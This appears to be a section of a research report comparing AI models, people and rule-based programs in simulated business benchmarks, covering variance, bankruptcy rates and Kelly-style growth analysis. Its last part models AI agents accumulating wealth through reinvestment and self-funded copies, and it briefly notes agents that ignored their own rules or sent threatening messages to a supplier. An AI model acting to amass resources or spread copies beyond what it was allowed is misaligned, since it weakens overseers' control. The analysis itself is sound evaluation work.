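A claim about how widely human results vary may be true of different people but false of one person's repeated attempts. Suppose Anna runs a simulated shop twice and earns $900 and $1,100, while Ben earns $1,900 and $2,100. Each person's results differ by only $200, but Ben earns $1,000 more than Anna on average. A test that gave each of them one attempt would record a wide spread, even though both are consistent. Repeated runs of one model are more like Anna's two attempts than like the gap between Anna and Ben, because the same model plays every time.

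The participant's estimate was about repeated attempts by one person. Most experiments measure differences between people instead.

### Forty sellers in an auction

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared three models with 40 people from earlier experiments at a US university. Each person sold one item per round for 60 rounds. Before seeing the bids, they set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, between 0 and 100. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was higher. If no bid reached the reserve price, the seller earned nothing. Each model played as 40 agents, each given the age, gender and field of study of a real participant.

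| | Mean reserve price | Standard deviation of price | Mean profit per round | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 27.31 | 23.25 | 32.83 | 30.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.37 | 8.44 | 34.54 | 28.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.22 | 7.60 | 34.13 | 28.38 |
| GPT-4o | 16.12 | 11.68 | 33.00 | 29.45 |

People's prices varied two to three times as much as the models', but their profits per round varied only slightly more. The bids mostly determined the profit, so very different prices often led to the same result. A business test that reports only final balances could likewise miss large differences in behaviour.

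The human figure of 23.25 covers all 2,400 prices, so it combines differences between people with each person's changes from round to round. Feng and colleagues also measured how much each participant's own prices varied. For about three-quarters of the people, prices varied at least as much as if they had picked at random from four equally likely prices. The models rarely exceeded the equivalent of 2.3 equally likely prices.

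The models' steadiness did not mean that they played well. The profits fit a version of the auction in which the average bidder values the item at 25. With a single bidder, a reserve price of *r* then earns on average

*r* × (1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3))

A seller facing one bidder does best with a price of about 42, which earns 10.5 on average. Under standard auction theory, the same price is best for any number of bidders. With one bidder, GPT-4o asked for 2 on average, a price that earns about 1.5, and it made much the same mistake each time.

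These choices could change earnings only a little. Averaged over the four group sizes (1, 4, 7 and 10 bidders), an auction with the best reserve price should earn 37.7 per round, and one with no reserve price should earn 33.2. Feng and colleagues report that the models made significantly more total profit than the people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead was only 5% and GPT-4o's was 0.5%.

Feng and colleagues ran each set-up three times with the same model and found correlations above 0.99 between the runs for both prices and profits. The bids were the same each time, which partly explains the match in profits but not the match in prices. But a model's consistency can depend on the task, since the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in three of its five Vending-Bench runs and failed in the other two.

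Feng and colleagues also tried to make the models behave more like people. Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests that they were already cautious. In another test, the models saw a person's first 30 rounds and had to continue in the same style. This reduced the gap between the models' and people's price distributions from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models still varied less than the people.

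The second task was the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing the day's demand. Demand was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best order is 300 × (*p* − *c*)/*p*, where *p* is the selling price and *c* the cost of a paper. If a paper costs $4 and sells for $10, the best order is 180. Over 30 rounds, the models stayed close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied a lot and often missed it.

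### Nine experiments replayed with models

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar pattern in a wider set of tasks. They gave 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments on ordering, forecasting, auctions, queues and supply chains. Several laboratories had recently repeated these experiments with new participants, so the human results were unusually reliable.

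The models often reproduced the average effect. For example, people order too few of a high-profit product and too many of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models did the same. The largest Qwen model reproduced the findings of seven of the nine experiments. But all the models' answers were distributed differently from people's.

Zhang and colleagues split the mismatch between people's decisions and those of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, into a difference in averages and a difference in spread. The difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four experiments. In the newsvendor task, people's orders covered a wide range, while the models' orders were concentrated on a few values. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first often moved its average closer to the human average but did little to widen its spread.

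The models' written reasons suggest why. When demand was uncertain, they often settled on one quantity and kept ordering it. People reacted to the last round, ordering more after running out and less after having stock left over. Some of the human variation was therefore a response to events, even if a poor one, and people's results over a whole year would not necessarily vary as much.

There were exceptions when several agents had to work together. In the beer game, a supply-chain exercise long used in business schools, the variance of GPT-4's orders spiked in the roles furthest from the customer. Zhang and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their findings may not apply to the models in recent business tests.

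### When one decision affects the next

The auction and newsvendor tasks restart every round, so a bad price in round 10 does not affect round 11, unlike a bad order in a simulated shop. Suppose each decision adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If errors disappear after each round, the standard deviation after 60 rounds is still 1. If they add up, it is about 7.7. If the accumulated error also grows by 5% a round, as early profits or debts might, it is about 58. A model whose single decisions vary less than a person's could therefore still have more variable results after a year.

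The beer game is closer to a simulated business because errors do carry over. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order from the next company up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and for late orders, deliveries usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small rise in demand can lead each company to order more than the one before it, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

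Two studies of the game measured different kinds of variation in how models play, so their findings are compatible. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of models showed the bullwhip effect, but that their orders varied much less than those of human teams. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues repeated identical games and found that the total costs of many earlier models varied by 13 to 46% of the mean.

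Long and colleagues also found that differences between runs grew over time even when customer demand was the same. An early difference in one order changed the stock and the backlog, which changed later orders. Sampling several answers for each decision did not remove these differences, which suggests that they came from how the model places orders and not only from random word choice.

The human baseline was more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts. Many of the earlier models had costs about ten times as high as those of the student teams. The best set-up, a small Qwen model with shared data, a tuned prompt and limits on orders, had average costs up to 80% lower than the students' over 30 games. The students played without those aids, so this result compares a whole system with unaided people.

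Even the beer game leaves out the failures that caused much of the spread in Vending-Bench. Its players only choose how much to order each week, so they can't close the business or send a thousand messages threatening a supplier. The short experiments are good evidence that people vary more than models in routine decisions, but they provide little evidence about who is more likely to stop running a business altogether.

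### Eight simulated years with 249 students

The best evidence on differences between people comes from a longer business simulation. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compares the first full runs of 249 MBA students at a leading US university with those of 34 models. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years, each year setting prices, forecasting sales and dividing a research budget between an established battery and a new technology that may take years to pay off. A player who misses the forecasts too badly or loses money three years in a row is fired, which ends the run.

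The students made an average total profit of $62.1 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million. Multiplying the standard error by √249 gives a standard deviation of about $80 million, or 130% of the mean. If profits followed a bell curve, about one student in five would have lost money. The standard deviation was between $73 million and $86 million in each of the five years of data, so one unusual class does not explain the wide spread.

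For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains in the first Vending-Bench had a standard deviation of at least 92% of their mean. The two simulations are too different to rank people against models on this basis, but people clearly can vary a great deal in a simulated business. Their differences did not come from the simulator they used, which has no random events and always gives the same result for the same decisions.

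Some of the spread arose because the students could choose to favour profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Their total revenue varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 32% of the mean. The students worked unsupervised for one to two hours, and Allen and McDonald call the comparison with models imperfect. The students' course had covered this kind of dilemma, and some in the later classes may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to.

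o3-mini and several other models from around early 2025 beat the average student on a score that gave equal weight to profit, revenue and final sales of the new technology. Later models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the students because they protected the old business and neglected the new one. The ranking changed in an easier version where nobody could be fired, with GPT-5.2 coming first and o3-mini doing noticeably worse.

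Allen and McDonald used only first runs so that practice would not affect the scores. That is sensible for a baseline, but it means these results don't show how much one student would vary over several attempts, as in Anna's $200.

### The car company game of 2024

An earlier comparison received more press attention but offers weaker evidence. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), 344 people played a game based on real car industry data between February and July 2024. heise online's *AI as boss* describes them as students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. A firm founded by one of the researchers designed the game. The school reports that AI did better on market share and profit but struggled with unpredictable shocks.

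The researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted in the Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), compared GPT-4o with four people, the two best students and two executives. The comparison was therefore smaller than the number 344 suggests. Choosing the best students sets a high standard for the model, but it hides how much the participants differed.

The best-known result is that a virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes a passage from the article that includes this result, but the school's own account doesn't mention it. Neither gives the number of GPT-4o runs, so we can't use the dismissal to estimate how often the model would fail. The game is useful mainly as an early example of an agent that made high profits and was still dismissed.

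### What a sound human baseline needs

The more people's results differ, the more people a human baseline needs. If the standard deviation is 25% of the mean, close to the spread in *StoreBench*, about seven people are enough for a 95% confidence interval that extends 25% on either side of the mean. A standard deviation of 70% requires about 33 people, and the 130% found among the MBA students requires more than 100. These figures assume roughly bell-shaped results. Vending-Bench tested one person and EcoGym tested three, which is too few even if the standard deviation is only 25%.

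Designers also have to decide whose performance the baseline should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults, which suits a claim about people in general. If the claim is that an agent could replace a shop manager, the baseline should come from shop managers. Designers should report the two groups' scores separately, because an average of beginners and experts doesn't show how well either group performs.

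*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving human participants strong incentives and suitable tools, because people who lack them produce an artificially low baseline. In a business test, the incentive could be a payment that rises with the participant's final balance. The payment should follow the same scoring rule as the model's result.

People and models should start with the same information and commands, but identical conditions are not always fair. A person, unlike a model, needs a readable screen and a few minutes to learn the buttons. Practice on a different business would teach the controls without revealing which products sell. People also need enough time to think. If they can't finish a simulated year, researchers can compare everyone's balance on the last day that all participants reached.

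Repeated attempts are the only way to separate differences between people from one person's unreliability. If *k* people each play *m* times, the variance of the human average is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*k* × *m*)

*B* is the variance between people's long-run averages, and *W* is the variance between one person's attempts. More attempts per person reduce only the error that *W* adds to the group's average, so recruiting more people is usually a better way to make that average precise. But estimating *W* requires at least two attempts per person.

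Practice complicates this, since most people will do better the second time. Researchers could change the products and suppliers between attempts and calculate the change in each person's score. Half the variance of those changes is an estimate of *W*, and everyone improving by the same amount does not affect it. Testing 20 people twice, for five hours each time, would take 200 hours. That would be enough to test whether the Vending-Bench participant's confidence was justified, at least for the first two simulated months.

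## Bankruptcy and fixed-rule baselines in the tests of 2026

Testing people over a simulated year takes so long that several designers in 2026 instead compared models with programs that follow fixed rules and cost almost nothing to rerun. Beating such a program is stronger evidence of a model's ability when the rules are good. Some of these tests also counted bankruptcies, which depend on fees and starting cash as well as on the agent.

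### A stock-control program against five models

In *AutoVend*, where an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, Shi and colleagues compared five models with a program built from two textbook methods of inventory control. One is the general solution to the newsvendor problem, in which the best stock level covers demand with probability

*u* / (*u* + *o*)

Here *u* is the profit lost on each missing unit and *o* is the cost of each unit left over. If a drink earns 2 yuan and a leftover one costs 0.50 yuan, the stock should cover demand 80% of the time. If weekly sales average 40 drinks with a standard deviation of 10, that means stocking about 48.

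The other method turns this target into an order. If the business has 20 drinks in stock and 10 on the way, it orders 18. The program recalculates its targets from the last 30 days of sales and refills machines once a week. It chooses products by their past sales and tests whether price changes raise gross profit. It uses only information that is also available to the models.

The table gives final net worth in thousands of yuan. Each model ran three times, starting with 40,000 yuan.

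| | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 11% |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 46% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three runs. None of the other four models beat the program in any run, so a few bad runs can't explain their low averages. All 15 runs ended above the starting balance.

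Sonnet's results were consistent, varying no more than GPT-6.1 Sol's in relative terms, but it earned less than half as much as the program. It wasted almost no stock, but its machines were only about a third full on average and completely empty on 25% of machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable goods.

Kimi K3 was less predictable than Sonnet. The mean and standard deviation of its three runs imply that its worst run ended with between about 43,000 and 67,000 yuan and its best with between about 116,000 and 140,000. Sonnet's worst run ended with at least 90,000 yuan and its best with no more than about 116,000. Sonnet is clearly the safer choice, although Kimi's best run was probably better than Sonnet's.

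Kimi made some mistakes that are impossible for the program, which subtracts existing stock from every order. Between days 136 and 169 of one run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times, including products that had not sold at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one of them in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more. In another run, the simulator rejected all 49 of Kimi's restocking instructions on day 170 because the warehouse did not hold enough of the products.

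Shi and colleagues estimate that even GPT-6.1 Sol could have raised its gross profit by about 30 yuan per machine per day, or roughly 109,000 yuan over the whole run, by setting better prices for the same stock.

### Weak programs and strong ones

Some rule-based programs are much easier to beat. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a bargaining simulator called TERMS-Bench. An agent bargains over a single price, and its score is the share it captures of the gap between the buyer's and the seller's limits, or zero if there is no deal. The paper's three rule-based programs move 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer, whatever the other side does.

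The best of these programs scored 0.387, and 12 of the 13 models scored at least 0.522, but the programs are so simple that beating them is weak evidence that a model bargains well. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.189, below all three programs, mainly because it reached a deal in only about half of the cases where one was possible.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard. Its agents start with $80,000 and spend 30 simulated days running a shop that sells to business customers in several countries. They choose suppliers, apply for permits, set prices and answer customers. Pan and colleagues also wrote complete business strategies as programs and ran them in the same market.

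The strongest program estimates demand and profit for each product in each country, updates these estimates as sales come in, and moves money towards the combinations that look most profitable. It finished with $436,195. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average of $188,488 over ten runs. The program's profit was 3.3 times Gemini's average profit. Gemini's results had a standard deviation of $66,641, so none of its runs can have ended above about $378,000.

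Pan and colleagues call these strategies expert-designed, but no expert played the game. They are still better evidence than Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate for Vending-Bench 2, because a program earned $436,195 in this market. The models therefore had enough information to make at least that much.

A fixed-rule program's earnings don't show that a person would have made that much. Designers know how the simulator works and can revise a program after watching it play, while a model begins every run without that experience. The gap between the program's and the model's results therefore reflects both business skill and knowledge of the simulator. Picking the best of several strategies also raises the baseline, since one of them may happen to suit the simulated market.

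A human participant's result would show how well someone can run the business without knowing its rules, and would also reflect the person's misunderstandings and tiredness. A person might also find a way to make money that the designers had not thought of, which a fixed program can't do.

Programs are better for finding out why a strategy works, because researchers can change one habit and run everything else again. Pan and colleagues did this with pricing in ten versions of the market:

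| Pricing rule | Mean final net worth | Mean orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all costs and adjust to competition and sales | $144,069 | – |
| Keep a fixed high mark-up | $93,806 | 48 |
| Price close to purchase cost | $35,697 | 573 |

The shop with the lowest prices sold almost 12 times as much as the one with the highest prices, but lost over half its capital. The sensible rule earned a good profit, but only a third of what the strongest program held at the end of the main test. Three models averaged more than $144,069 in that test, though this comparison is rough because the markets differ. Programs "designed by people" can evidently do better or worse than the leading models.

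### What a bankrupt run adds to the average

*E-Commerce Bench* has no human or program baseline, but it gives the fullest account of bankruptcies. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, and each run started with 100,000 yuan. The table shows 11 of the models, with assets in thousands of yuan.

| | Mean final assets | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
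| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 130 | 2 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.1 | 11 | 4 of 5 |

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, all from four models. The simulator declares a company bankrupt when its bank balance is negative on ten mornings in a row. Fan and colleagues include whatever money the company still has in the model's average, while EnterpriseArena scores a bankrupt company as zero. Leaving such runs out would inflate the averages of the models that go bankrupt most often.

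This choice matters for GPT-5.5, which would rank second instead of third if its bankrupt runs were excluded. Two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before the company had received any revenue. Assuming those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million yuan.

The average can also hide bankruptcies. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 259,000 yuan and Opus 4.6 averaged 258,000. Opus 4.7 survived all five years, while Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two runs and made up for it in the others.

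The early bankruptcies came from spending too fast. If day 17 was the tenth overdrawn morning, GPT-5.5 had run out of cash by day 8. Opening and running four stores until then would have cost at most about 6,000 yuan, so nearly all of the 100,000 yuan must have gone on other things, mainly stock. The platform holds customers' payments for nine days after the goods ship, and the agent then has to transfer the money to the bank. In all 90 runs, no money was ready to transfer before day 15.

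On 66 of the 177 mornings when an agent's bank balance was negative, the platform already held enough of the company's money to cover the shortfall, and the agent only had to transfer it. No tool showed how many mornings in a row the account had been overdrawn, so an agent that didn't keep count could not know how close it was to bankruptcy.

Holding more cash would have prevented such failures but left less to invest. The three models that always kept at least 15,000 yuan in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most had the smallest average cash balances. A bankruptcy can therefore result from either poor management or a risk that is usually profitable.

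### Surviving without making money

Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt in *E-Commerce Bench* and its results varied little, but their mean and standard deviation imply that all five runs ended below the starting balance. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt either, although it finished one year with 6,290 yuan and another with 358,790.

*CEO Arena* gives more evidence that survival and profit can diverge. Its eight competing companies trade for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 in stock. A company's score is the change in the total value of its cash and stock. A bankrupt company stops trading, but its score still includes stock it holds or has paid for.

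The test has nine competitors: eight models and the rule-based Rule CEO. Eight of the nine compete in each market. The researchers ran all nine possible line-ups with three seeds each, so every competitor has 24 results.

| | Mean score | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 of 24 |
| Rule CEO | −$47,300 | 0 of 24 |
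| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 of 24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 of 24 |

Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 lost money. Five competitors never went bankrupt, and their average results ranged from a profit of $116,940 to a loss of $119,790.

Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt, but DeepSeek V4 Flash lost less on average despite one bankruptcy. The difference is only $5,290, so the order of their averages could easily be luck. If DeepSeek's bankrupt company ended with almost nothing, it lost about $516,000, and the model's other 23 companies lost about $97,000 each on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 went bankrupt equally often, but Sonnet lost almost twice as much on average.

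Bankruptcies also do not explain most of Doubao's score, the worst in the table. Assuming its nine bankrupt companies ended with almost nothing, its other 15 still lost an average of about $386,000 each.

Rule CEO did better than five of the eight models. Its designers chose it by testing rules in 75 simulated markets without language models. It still lost about 9% of its starting value on average, so a company could beat it without making a profit.

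In *Business Arena*, Pan and colleagues count the runs that at least preserved the starting capital, rather than focusing on survival. Just over half of the 150 runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average, lost money in one of its ten runs, while the next four models never did. Qwen 3.8 Max lost money in seven of its ten runs, but its few good runs were profitable enough to bring its average profit to $9,423.

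### Fees and starting cash

Whether an agent can go bankrupt at all depends partly on the designers. TERMS-Bench has a version that makes this easy to see. The agent bargains over a series of deals and carries its cash from one to the next. After each deal, the balance is

*C* + *P* − (*b* + *r* × *n*)

*C* is the previous balance, *P* is the profit on the deal, *b* is a fixed cost, and *r* is the cost of each of the *n* rounds of bargaining. The company goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero.

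Suppose an agent starts with $40 and earns $5 on each deal, but pays a fixed $4 per deal plus $0.50 per round. If it needs two rounds per deal, it breaks even and can continue indefinitely, but if it needs six, it loses $2 per deal and runs out of money after 20 deals. Without these running costs, the slower agent would gain $5 per deal and never go bankrupt.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in a simulated business with running costs. Five never went bankrupt and finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of four series and averaged $110. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its series and averaged about $21.

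GPT-4o-mini's 50% bankruptcy rate depends on those settings as much as on the model. With no running costs, an agent can only go bankrupt by making bad deals. The number of deals and the possible loss on each are limited, so a large enough starting balance would keep any agent solvent, however badly it bargained.

The same is true of the longer business tests. The next table shows how long the starting cash would cover the fixed fees of a company that bought and sold nothing. The *E-Commerce Bench* estimate is for an agent that opens four stores at once and pays the highest listed fee for each.

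| | Starting cash | Fixed fees per day | Days covered | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoVend* | 40,000 yuan | 80 yuan | 500 | 180 days |
| *Business Arena* | $80,000 | $200 | 400 | 30 days |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | 100,000 yuan | 520 yuan | 188 | 365 days |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | $2 | 250 | 365 days |

An idle agent would finish *AutoVend* with 25,600 yuan, whereas every model made a profit. In *Business Arena*, an agent that bought nothing would finish with $74,000, more than six of the 15 models averaged.

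Bankruptcy rates from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests have similar fees, starting cash and payment delays. Designers could report an idle agent's results beside the models' results as a simple way to show how easy it is to avoid bankruptcy.

### One simulated market or several

Shi et al. ran every model in *AutoVend* with the same seed, and Fan et al. and Pan et al. also each used a single fixed world for their rankings. This makes comparisons fairer because no model gets an easier year than another.

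A simulation with fixed events can favour one way of doing business. *E-Commerce Bench* puts market events on the same dates in every run, including a storm that raises demand for food and cuts demand for clothes and shoes. An agent that tends to open clothing stores will suffer from that storm every time. Five more runs would confirm its low score but would not show how it does in a year without the storm.

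More runs in one world can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues calculate that lasting differences between models account for about 63% of the variation in *Business Arena* scores for single runs and 94% for averages of ten. They add that these figures apply only to the market they used.

In *AutoVend*, Shi and colleagues also ran their program with three different seeds, which gives some idea of how much luck in the market affects the results. The program averaged 208,730 yuan, with a standard deviation of only 2,260. GPT-6.1 Sol's results varied 15 times as much even with the seed held constant, so most of the spread in the models' scores probably comes from their own decisions.

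This doesn't prove that the models' ranking would stay the same with other seeds. The program always responds to a bad week with the same moderate adjustment, while a model might overreact and change its whole plan. New seeds also change only the chance events, not the products or the 20 sites, which come from real sales records. A model that does well with these products and sites might do worse with others.

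*CEO Arena* used three seeds, and a single seed could have hidden or reversed some of the effects it found. The researchers compared each market that included a given model with the same market when Rule CEO replaced that model. GPT-6 Astra raised the combined score of all eight companies with every seed. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it with one seed and lowered it with the other two, although its own company always did better than it had under Rule CEO. For four of the eight models, whether the model raised or lowered the combined score depended on the seed.

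Some of those differences may still come from the models. The researchers therefore ran all nine line-ups two more times with seed 11. The overall ranking stayed the same when they averaged the three sets of runs, but some models changed places in individual sets, and Qwen 3.8 Max's average switched between profit and loss. The researchers also measured how each model affected each rival. Only four of the 56 pairs had an average effect larger than its standard deviation across the five observations.

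Designers with a limited budget must choose between more seeds and more runs per seed. The earlier formula for several people who each play several times also applies here, with seeds in place of people. Suppose a model's long-run averages for different seeds have a standard deviation of $20,000, and its repeated runs with one seed have a standard deviation of $30,000. Ten runs with one seed give an average with a standard error of about $22,000, and more runs with that seed cannot bring it below $20,000. Two runs with each of five seeds reduce the standard error to about $13,000 with the same total number of runs, and the repeated runs still show how much the model's results vary when the market stays the same.

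## Whether the mean or the worst run says more about accumulating resources

Each run of a simulated business test starts with a fresh stake, but an agent that built up resources over a long time would keep its money and risk it again, either alone or as one of many copies. If many copies shared their money, the mean would predict their total wealth well, but a single agent could lose everything in one bad year, however high its average. The choice between the mean and the worst run also affects rankings, as when Andon Labs placed Gemini 3 Pro above Grok 4 even though Gemini's mean was lower.

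### Many copies with separate stakes

A hypothetical agent starts with $500 and, in each period, has an 80% chance of quadrupling its money and a 20% chance of losing all of it. After one period it has either $2,000 or nothing, so its mean result is $1,600 and its worst is zero.

An owner who gives $500 each to 100 independent copies can largely ignore the worst result. About 80 copies will succeed, and the expected total is $160,000, with a standard deviation of only $8,000. Each failed copy costs the owner $500 and doesn't affect the others. As the number of copies grows, the total gets closer, in percentage terms, to the number of copies times the mean.

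Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in two of its five runs of the first Vending-Bench, but it lost no more than $24 of its $500 each time. An owner who noticed could have restarted it with nearly all the money. If 60% of attempts succeed, as they did here, the owner would need only 1.7 attempts on average to get a success.

The argument for the mean assumes that a person or a program watches the copies, restarts the failed ones and moves money between them. Moving money becomes more important as time passes. Suppose 100 copies each keep their own money and stake all of it in every period. After ten periods, about 11 of them still have money. After 50 periods, the chance that any of them still has money is about 0.14%. If the copies instead pool their money and divide it equally after each period, they lose everything only if all 100 fail in the same period, which is practically impossible.

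The copies must also fail independently. Suppose that in 10% of periods some event ruins every copy at once, and that in the other periods each copy has a separate 11% chance of failing. Each copy still succeeds 80% of the time, so the mean is still $1,600. But the standard deviation of the average balance across 100 copies rises from $80 to about $540, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Even with pooling, the group has only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

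Models often share weaknesses in business tests. Models from three companies made the same delivery mistake in the first Vending-Bench. In *YC-Bench* (2026), some clients set out to harm the simulated company, and failing to detect them accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. One agent kept a blacklist of such clients and then violated it, while another wrote a correct rule and immediately ignored it. A model can have this kind of weakness and still earn a lot. In Fan and colleagues' online-store test, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

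Copies with the same weakness don't necessarily fail at the same time. Three of Sonnet's five runs succeeded, although all five used the same model. Copies would fail together if something exposed the weakness in all of them at once, such as a fraudulent supplier contacting every copy or a faulty update to the model. Separate runs can't show how often this would happen.

Copies may also take customers from one another. Andon Labs reports price wars in the Arena version of Vending-Bench 2, where several agents run machines at the same location. The average balance of an agent alone at its location would therefore overstate what each copy would earn if they all sold to the same people.

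### One agent that reinvests everything

The quadrupling agent does much worse alone if it stakes all its money every period. Its money multiplies by 3.2 per period on average, but it has only a 10.7% chance of lasting ten periods. By the end of the fourth period, it is more likely than not to have lost everything.

A second invented agent multiplies its money by 1.5 every period, so it turns $500 into $28,833 in ten periods. The first agent's average is $56.3 million, almost 2,000 times as much, but it ends with $524 million in 10.7% of cases and with nothing in the rest.

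Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, analysed this problem using a gambler with a private wire. The wire gives him the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while he can still bet at even odds, but some of the results are wrong. If he stakes everything each time, he maximises his expected capital, yet he will probably be broke after many bets. Kelly therefore looked for the fraction *f* of his capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The growth rate per bet is

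*q* × log₂(1 + *f*) + *p* × log₂(1 − *f*)

The best fraction to bet is *q* − *p*, where *q* is the chance that the wire is right and *p* the chance that it is wrong. If the wire is right 80% of the time, the gambler should bet 60% of his capital, which will then typically grow by about 21% per bet. Kelly showed that if the betting never ends, this gambler will almost certainly get ahead of one who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead.

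The same method gives the quadrupling agent a best stake of about 73% of its money. With the other 27% in reserve, a success multiplies its total capital by 3.2. After ten periods, this agent has a 12% chance of being behind the steady one, but it is usually far ahead.

Dividing money among copies also reduces the danger. Suppose a successful agent uses its $2,000 to start four copies with $500 each, and each successful copy does the same, which mathematicians call a branching process. The first agent still has a 20% chance of failing before it makes any copies. After that, a single failure destroys only a small part of the wealth, so the chance that every agent eventually fails is barely above 20%.

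The table compares the four cases after ten periods, starting with one agent and $500.

| | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent stakes everything | $56.3 million | $0 | 10.7% |
| One agent stakes 73% | $7.4 million | $391,000 | 100% |
| Successful agents fund independent copies | $56.3 million | over $60 million | about 80% |
| One agent always makes 1.5 times its money | $28,833 | $28,833 | 100% |

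The first and third rows have the same mean and the same 20% failure rate for each attempt, but very different chances of survival. The third row would end with over 100,000 separate businesses, each needing its own customers.

An agent's worst run can reflect how much money it risks as well as how well it trades. The two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt on day 17 of *E-Commerce Bench* had spent nearly all their cash in about a week. If the same agent had followed a rule to keep some cash in reserve, it might have avoided the bankruptcies and still had similar good runs.

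### The dispute over growth rates

Kelly limited his advice to particular circumstances. If the game stops after a known number of bets, the best choice depends on how much worse it is for the gambler to be broke than to be rich. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise his expected gain on each bet, so the mean is the right criterion.

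In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), the physicist Ole Peters distinguishes an ensemble average, over imagined copies of a person, from a time average, over one person's history. A system is ergodic if the two are equal. Repeatedly reinvested wealth isn't ergodic, as the quadrupling agent illustrates.

Peters considers an ensemble average meaningful only if many participants really exist and agree to share what they win, or if the average matches what one participant would experience over time. A fleet of agents that pools its money meets the first condition.

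*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) explains the difference with two limits. The ensemble average is the limit as the number of copies grows without end, and the time average is the limit as time does. For reinvested wealth, the two averages differ. After 50 periods, an owner would need about 70,000 separate copies of the quadrupling agent to expect even one to have money left, although the ensemble average would be enormous.

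Economists object to treating the growth rate as a general guide to decisions. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) responded to a 2019 article by Peters with a counterexample. A person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, so the person is sure to end with less than a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance in each round of multiplying wealth by 10, and otherwise reduces it to almost nothing. More than 99.9% of the time, the person ends with $10 million.

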